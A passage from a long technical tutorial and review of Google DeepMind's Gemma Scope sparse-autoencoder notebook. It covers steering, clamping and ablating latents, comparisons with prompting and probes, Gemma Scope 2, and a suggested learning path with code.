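    print(strength, tokenizer.decode(out[0], skip_special_tokens=True))
```

Wu used a strength of 100. The answer starts normally, with the poodle's French origin and curly, hypoallergenic fur. Then it gives the doodle's origin as "Space-travel, time-travel or a blend", depending on the dog's ancestry, and offers the user a time-travelling doodle.

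The result is charming, but it is only one random sample, and Wu doesn't print an unsteered answer next to it. Running the code produces one, because its list of strengths includes zero. It would also help to steer with an unrelated latent at strength 100, because a big enough push in any direction may make the model write strange things. Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide describes how to steer without code. The user picks latents by label or number, sets each strength with a slider, and gets the default and steered answers side by side.

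Wu's second experiment copies the value of latent 10004 from one token of the text "Origin (general) Space-travel, time-travel" to the last token of the dog question, so there is no need to choose a strength. The ten tokens whose next-token scores rise most include "teleport", "transporter", "space", "multiverse", "universes" and several other forms of "transport". None of the ten is a word for time. On this one prompt, "science-fiction travel" would be as good a label for the latent as "time travel". However, the intervention probably also replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which could shift some scores by itself.

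### Adding, clamping and ablating

Clamping sets a latent to a chosen value instead of adding to whatever is there. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, first compute the part of the activation that the SAE misses, $e = x - \hat{x}$. They then set latent $j$ to $\alpha$, decode, and add $e$ back. Since only one latent has changed, everything else cancels:

$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_j)\, d_j$$

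where $f_j$ is the latent's original value. Clamping is therefore the same as adding, except that the push is smaller if the latent is already active. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives zero-ablation, which removes the latent's contribution. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) there is also mean-ablation, which sets the latent to its average value on the task. The table shows how far each operation moves the activation along $d_j$:

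| Operation | Latent at 30 | Latent at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 100 | +100 | +100 |
| Clamp to 100 | +70 | +100 |
| Zero-ablate | −30 | 0 |
| Add −100 | −100 | −100 |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Adding −100 to a token where the latent is inactive pushes the activation to a place that the latent can't represent, since latent values are never negative. This removes nothing, although Neuronpedia's guide describes a negative strength as removing the feature. Ablation shows what the model does without a latent.

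Some methods leave out $e$. Hussein and colleagues describe steering as editing a latent, decoding, and replacing the original activation with the result. The measured effect then includes the effect of the reconstruction error, as it does with SAELens' default setting. Running the model with the unedited reconstruction shows how large the error's effect is.

### How hard to push

Gemma Scope's decoder directions have length 1, so a steering strength of 100 moves the activation a distance of 100. How large that is depends on the average length of the activations at that layer, which you can compute with `x[:, 1:].norm(dim=-1).mean()`. It also depends on the latent, so AxBench multiplies the steering factor by the latent's highest recorded activation, and tries 14 factors for every concept.

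Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give an example of what to look for. They steered with a layer-22 latent that promotes "hair", starting from the prompt "She saw a". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in the distance dressed in black, as it would have without steering. At the best strength, it wrote about a girl in the crowd, "her hair a mess". At high strength, it wrote "hair" over and over. A layer-8 latent that responds to the word "primary" had no good setting. As the strength increased, it went from having no visible effect to making the model repeat "school" endlessly, as if the previous word had been "primary".

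Repetition is the easiest sign to spot that steering is too strong, but the answers usually get worse before the model starts repeating itself. In AxBench, increasing the steering factor always made the model follow instructions less well, with every steering method. With steering in earlier layers, the concept also began to disappear from the answers once the factor passed a certain point.

### Does it work better than asking?

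For most practical purposes, steering with latents is not the best way to make a model include a concept in its answers. AxBench compared steering with prompting the model to include the concept, and with several other methods. For each concept, the chat models answered ten ordinary instructions, five to choose the steering factor and five for the test. A language model then gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it incorporated the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

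| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent, filtered (Arad and colleagues) | – | – | 0.546 | 0.470 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning. Difference in means, one of the simplest steering vectors, is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Unlike an SAE, it needs labelled examples, but with 144 per concept it beat the SAE at all four layers.

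The lowest possible steering score above zero is 1, for an answer with a 1 on all three ratings. The SAE average of 0.151 at layer 20 of the 2B model, the layer the notebook uses, therefore means that at least 85% of the steered answers got a zero on one or more ratings. Wu and colleagues partly blame Neuronpedia's labels, which they consider skewed towards individual words. Better labels alone may not be enough, though. Steering got slightly worse, with the average falling from 0.165 to 0.157, when they chose latents by how well those latents detected the concept.

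Arad and colleagues' explanation is that some latents mainly detect patterns in the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. To find latents that affect the output, they amplify each one on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether its promoted words become more likely as the next token. Computing this output score takes one run of the model per latent. In a sample of 100 latents from every layer of both models, high output scores were mostly in the last third of the layers. The notebook's SAE is in that range, at layer 20 of the 2B model, so it is a reasonable place to look for latents that steer.

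Arad and colleagues filtered out latents with low output scores, which gave the last row of the table. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but the filter accounts for only part of it. Their unfiltered SAE scores were already 0.293 and 0.387, well above AxBench's, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Compared with those scores, the filtered scores were 86% higher at layer 20 and 21% higher at layer 31. The filter also drops every concept whose latent fails the test, whereas the prompting and LoRA scores cover all the concepts. Choosing latents by their effect on the output clearly helps, but a reader who needs one particular concept benefits only if a good latent for it exists.

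The same limit applies to Jørgensen and Hansen's reply, in which they describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and matched each tag to latents that were often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They kept the 50 best pairs from each forum and chose a steering strength for each pair. On Gemma 2 9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA. Prompting still did better overall, although the latents nearly matched it at including the concept. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so good labels seem to have mattered more than the filter in their set-up.

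Later work in 2026 hasn't changed the overall conclusion. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the strongest statistical association with a behaviour are often not the best for steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language, where difference in means scored 84.5 on ordinary activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. They caution that the two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

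### What a successful push says about the label

Steering may be more useful for testing labels than for controlling a model. Jørgensen and Hansen overstate what it can establish when they argue that, because steering is a causal experiment, success would confirm a latent's true label. Steering shows what happens when someone pushes the model in a certain direction, whereas a label like "time travel" is usually also meant to describe what the latent does when nobody interferes. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample in which one part of a direction correlates with a concept but doesn't affect the output, and another part affects the output but is normally dormant. Editing the activation along that direction changes the model's answer through a route the model wasn't using before.

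The dog answer is therefore evidence that latent 10004's direction can make Gemma talk about time travel. Zero-ablating the latent on the wormhole prompt would better test whether Gemma uses it to answer that question. If the answer changes, the latent probably contributes to it, but an unchanged answer wouldn't rule that out, because other latents can carry the same information.

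## How well the notebook serves a newcomer now

The exercise requires basic Python, a Hugging Face account, and enough PyTorch to index a tensor and follow a short class definition. It uses no mathematics beyond matrix multiplication. The reader also needs a GPU, which Colab can supply, because Wu's version of the code explicitly moves its tensors to one and fails without it.

The notebook leaves training to a separate notebook and doesn't cover circuits, which are chains of latents that influence one another from layer to layer. It doesn't cover ablation either, so the reader never learns whether latent 10004 matters to the model's answer. The most serious gap is that it never compares SAEs with simpler methods. Someone who sees latent 10004 respond to a question about wormholes could easily conclude that an SAE is a good way to detect talk of time travel, when a keyword search might do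 better.

### Who has used it

Only a few sources discuss the notebook itself. Wu reproduced it and Arya retold it. According to Google DeepMind's technical paper on Gemma Scope 2, Callum McDougall adapted it for that release.

There is more evidence that people use the demo and the SAE weights, but neither requires the notebook. In January 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), a post on Neuronpedia's blog, still recommended starting with the original demo, and the page for the Gemma Scope 2 demo gives newcomers the same advice. ARENA, a training programme for people who want to work on AI safety, built SAE exercises on the 2024 weights, though Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions a plan to switch them to the new ones. The quick start in SAELens' documentation loads a 2024 SAE. For *Building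 Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the 2024 16k SAEs from four layers of Gemma 2 2B to help detect machine-written text.

### The newer notebook

Gemma Scope 2 covers a much wider range of models, and its SAEs for chat models are better matched to how people use them.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main language models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
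| Training text for chat SAEs | Ordinary text formatted as user prompts | Real user prompts with the model's own replies |
| Suggested SAE | Width 16k, L0 of 71 (the notebook's choice) | Width 64k or 262k, L0 of 30 to 60 |

The new SAEs also fix some known faults. One is feature absorption, where a general latent stays inactive on some inputs because a more specialised latent covers them. For example, a latent for dogs might stay at zero on "poodle" because there is already a poodle latent. Google DeepMind reduced this with a training method called Matryoshka, and added a penalty that eliminated latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

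The release emphasizes transcoders more, which are sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on a later one is linear, so they can calculate how much each latent contributed. Cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of all the MLPs in a model together, are available for the 270M and 1B models.

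For most purposes, Google DeepMind recommends residual-stream SAEs from four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. The announcement suggests a width of 262k, while Google DeepMind's model card for the 4B chat model suggests 64k or 256k (256k and 262k both mean 262,144 latents). The highest L0 band starts at 90 on one of these pages and 60 on the other, but the exact figure for an SAE is in its `config.json` file. For circuits, the team recommends transcoders on every layer, perhaps at width 16k to save compute.

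The 2024 notebook is the better starting point for most newcomers. Its expected outputs are known token by token, so mistakes are easy to catch, and the friendlier demo uses the same language model. The newer notebook is better for someone who can already hook a layer and wants to study refusals, jailbreaks or circuits. It may also suit a reader with a weak GPU, since the weights of Gemma 3 270M take up only about half a gigabyte at 16 bits.

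### Are SAEs still worth learning first?

Lewis Smith, who wrote the notebook, is also the first author of the best-known case against relying on SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in user prompts. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, using activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get round a model's refusals. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

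The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that weren't in the training data. The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage here, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up quirks of its training data.

The opposite happened. The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the entries in the ordinary activation. It had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents fitted it and worked on held-out prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the original SAEs' reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than probes trained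 on the true activations, so the SAEs were losing some of the relevant information.

SAEs did help the team find a spurious correlation in its data. One latent separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones by responding to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed differences like this before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could also detect spurious correlations and poor-quality data.

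Smith and colleagues deprioritised fundamental SAE research and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring mysterious behaviour in models.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe on this task. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people read the latents and choose which ones the classifier could use. Nanda replied that his change of mind also rested on other failed applications and known flaws such as absorption, and that such a large gap was still evidence against SAEs.

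Marks is probably right about what the experiment measured. Either way, someone who knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples of it should begin with a probe. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the same advice, and consider SAEs more compelling when a reusable set of latents helps researchers discover things or compare many questions.

The team released Gemma Scope 2 even though it had lost enthusiasm for designing better SAEs, because other researchers were using the existing ones to study models and few could afford to train a full suite. Google DeepMind credits the first release with enabling work on hallucination, on secret information stored in a model, and on training safer models.

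The most troubling evidence from 2026 concerns whether SAEs learn meaningful latents at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs alongside versions with some parts held at or near random values. Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | Ordinary SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
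| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If high scores showed that an SAE had found the model's own features, the partly random versions should have scored much lower. But these versions could still learn. In one, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction, so training could determine up to 36% of its squared length (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). The encoder had no such restriction.

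A second experiment, which doesn't have this problem, used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. JumpReLU SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered fewer than a tenth of the features, nearly all of them common ones. So a good score on the notebook's variance check is weak evidence that the latents are the right ones.

The evidence in favour of SAEs is mostly that serious research teams keep working on them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) introduced an open suite of SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models and promoted it as a practical tool for model development. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduced a new variant. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audited Gemma Scope 2 and its labels in order to test what practitioners use. This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison,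 since people can keep using a tool even when a simpler one would do better.

Specialising in SAEs straight away is therefore risky, but the notebook is still a reasonable first exercise. It is short, and most of what it teaches is material a learner would also need to train a linear probe: tokens, hooks, the residual stream and the shapes of activations.

### From the demo to a first project

A beginner can take the following route, moving on after passing the test at each stage:

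| Stage | Test |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's original demo | Label a latent, predict which of ten new sentences will activate it, and explain any misses |
| The notebook | Reproduce the fourteen active counts and explain why the first is 7,017 |
| SAELens tutorials | Get the same counts with SAELens, then ablate a latent without adding reconstruction error |
| ARENA's SAE exercises | Rebuild the main parts of a latent's Neuronpedia page from raw activations |
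| A small project | Name the strongest baseline you tried and show how the SAE compared with it |

The interactive explainer by Hussein and colleagues is a good alternative to the demo. The SAELens tutorials to do first are "Loading and Analysing Pre-Trained Sparse Autoencoders" and "Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens". The second covers the calculation behind Neuronpedia's lists of promoted words. The tutorials on training can wait, because a beginner doesn't need to know how to train an SAE.

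ARENA is a big step up. *New ARENA material* (2026) describes a reorganisation around the start of March 2026, which moved the exercises on individual SAEs to section 1.3.3 and those on circuits to 1.4.2. Older guides refer to a single section, 1.3.2. Each set of exercises takes about one or two days. The recommended prerequisite is section 1.1, in which learners build a transformer from scratch. Section 1.2, an introduction to mechanistic interpretability, also helps with some exercises. *Intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders colab* (McDougall, 2024) describes the earlier version, in which learners reproduce the parts of a latent's page one by one and then practise several ways of finding relevant latents.

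Section 1.3.1, on linear probes, is worth doing before the SAE exercises because it gives the learner a baseline for what follows, though ARENA doesn't require this order. ARENA used to discourage AI coding assistants but now suggests that more people use language models to get through the material faster, completing only the exercises that seem worthwhile. The hook and the SAE's encoder are still worth writing by hand at least once, since most of the notebook's silent errors come from those few lines.

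The list of open problems in Google DeepMind's 2025 technical paper is a better source of projects than the 2024 list, because the team revised it to reflect its change of view. The revised list gives priority to circuits and the debugging of strange behaviour over new SAE designs. It also includes a question well suited to a beginner, which is whether there are useful tasks on which SAEs can compete with simple baselines.

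A few days are enough to try this for time travel. The learner collects sentences with and without the concept, sets some aside for testing, and compares latent 10004 with the difference in means, which takes only a few lines:

```python
def acts(text):
    ids = tokenizer.encode(text, return_tensors="pt").to(model.device)
    return get_activation(20, ids)[0, 1:]      # leave out BOS

def average(texts):
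    return torch.stack([acts(t).mean(0) for t in texts]).mean(0)

d = average(train_with) - average(train_without)

def probe(text):
    return (acts(text) @ d).max().item()
```

Like the earlier `peak` function, `probe` takes the highest value over all the tokens, so the way values are combined doesn't favor either method. It is also worth comparing them with a keyword search and with whichever latent best separates the training sentences. The test sentences should come from a different source than the training sentences, such as film reviews if a language model wrote the training set.

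If the SAE outperforms the baseline, the next step is to look for a better baseline. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the same researchers as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reports that promising SAE results misled them several times, and that the improvements disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.
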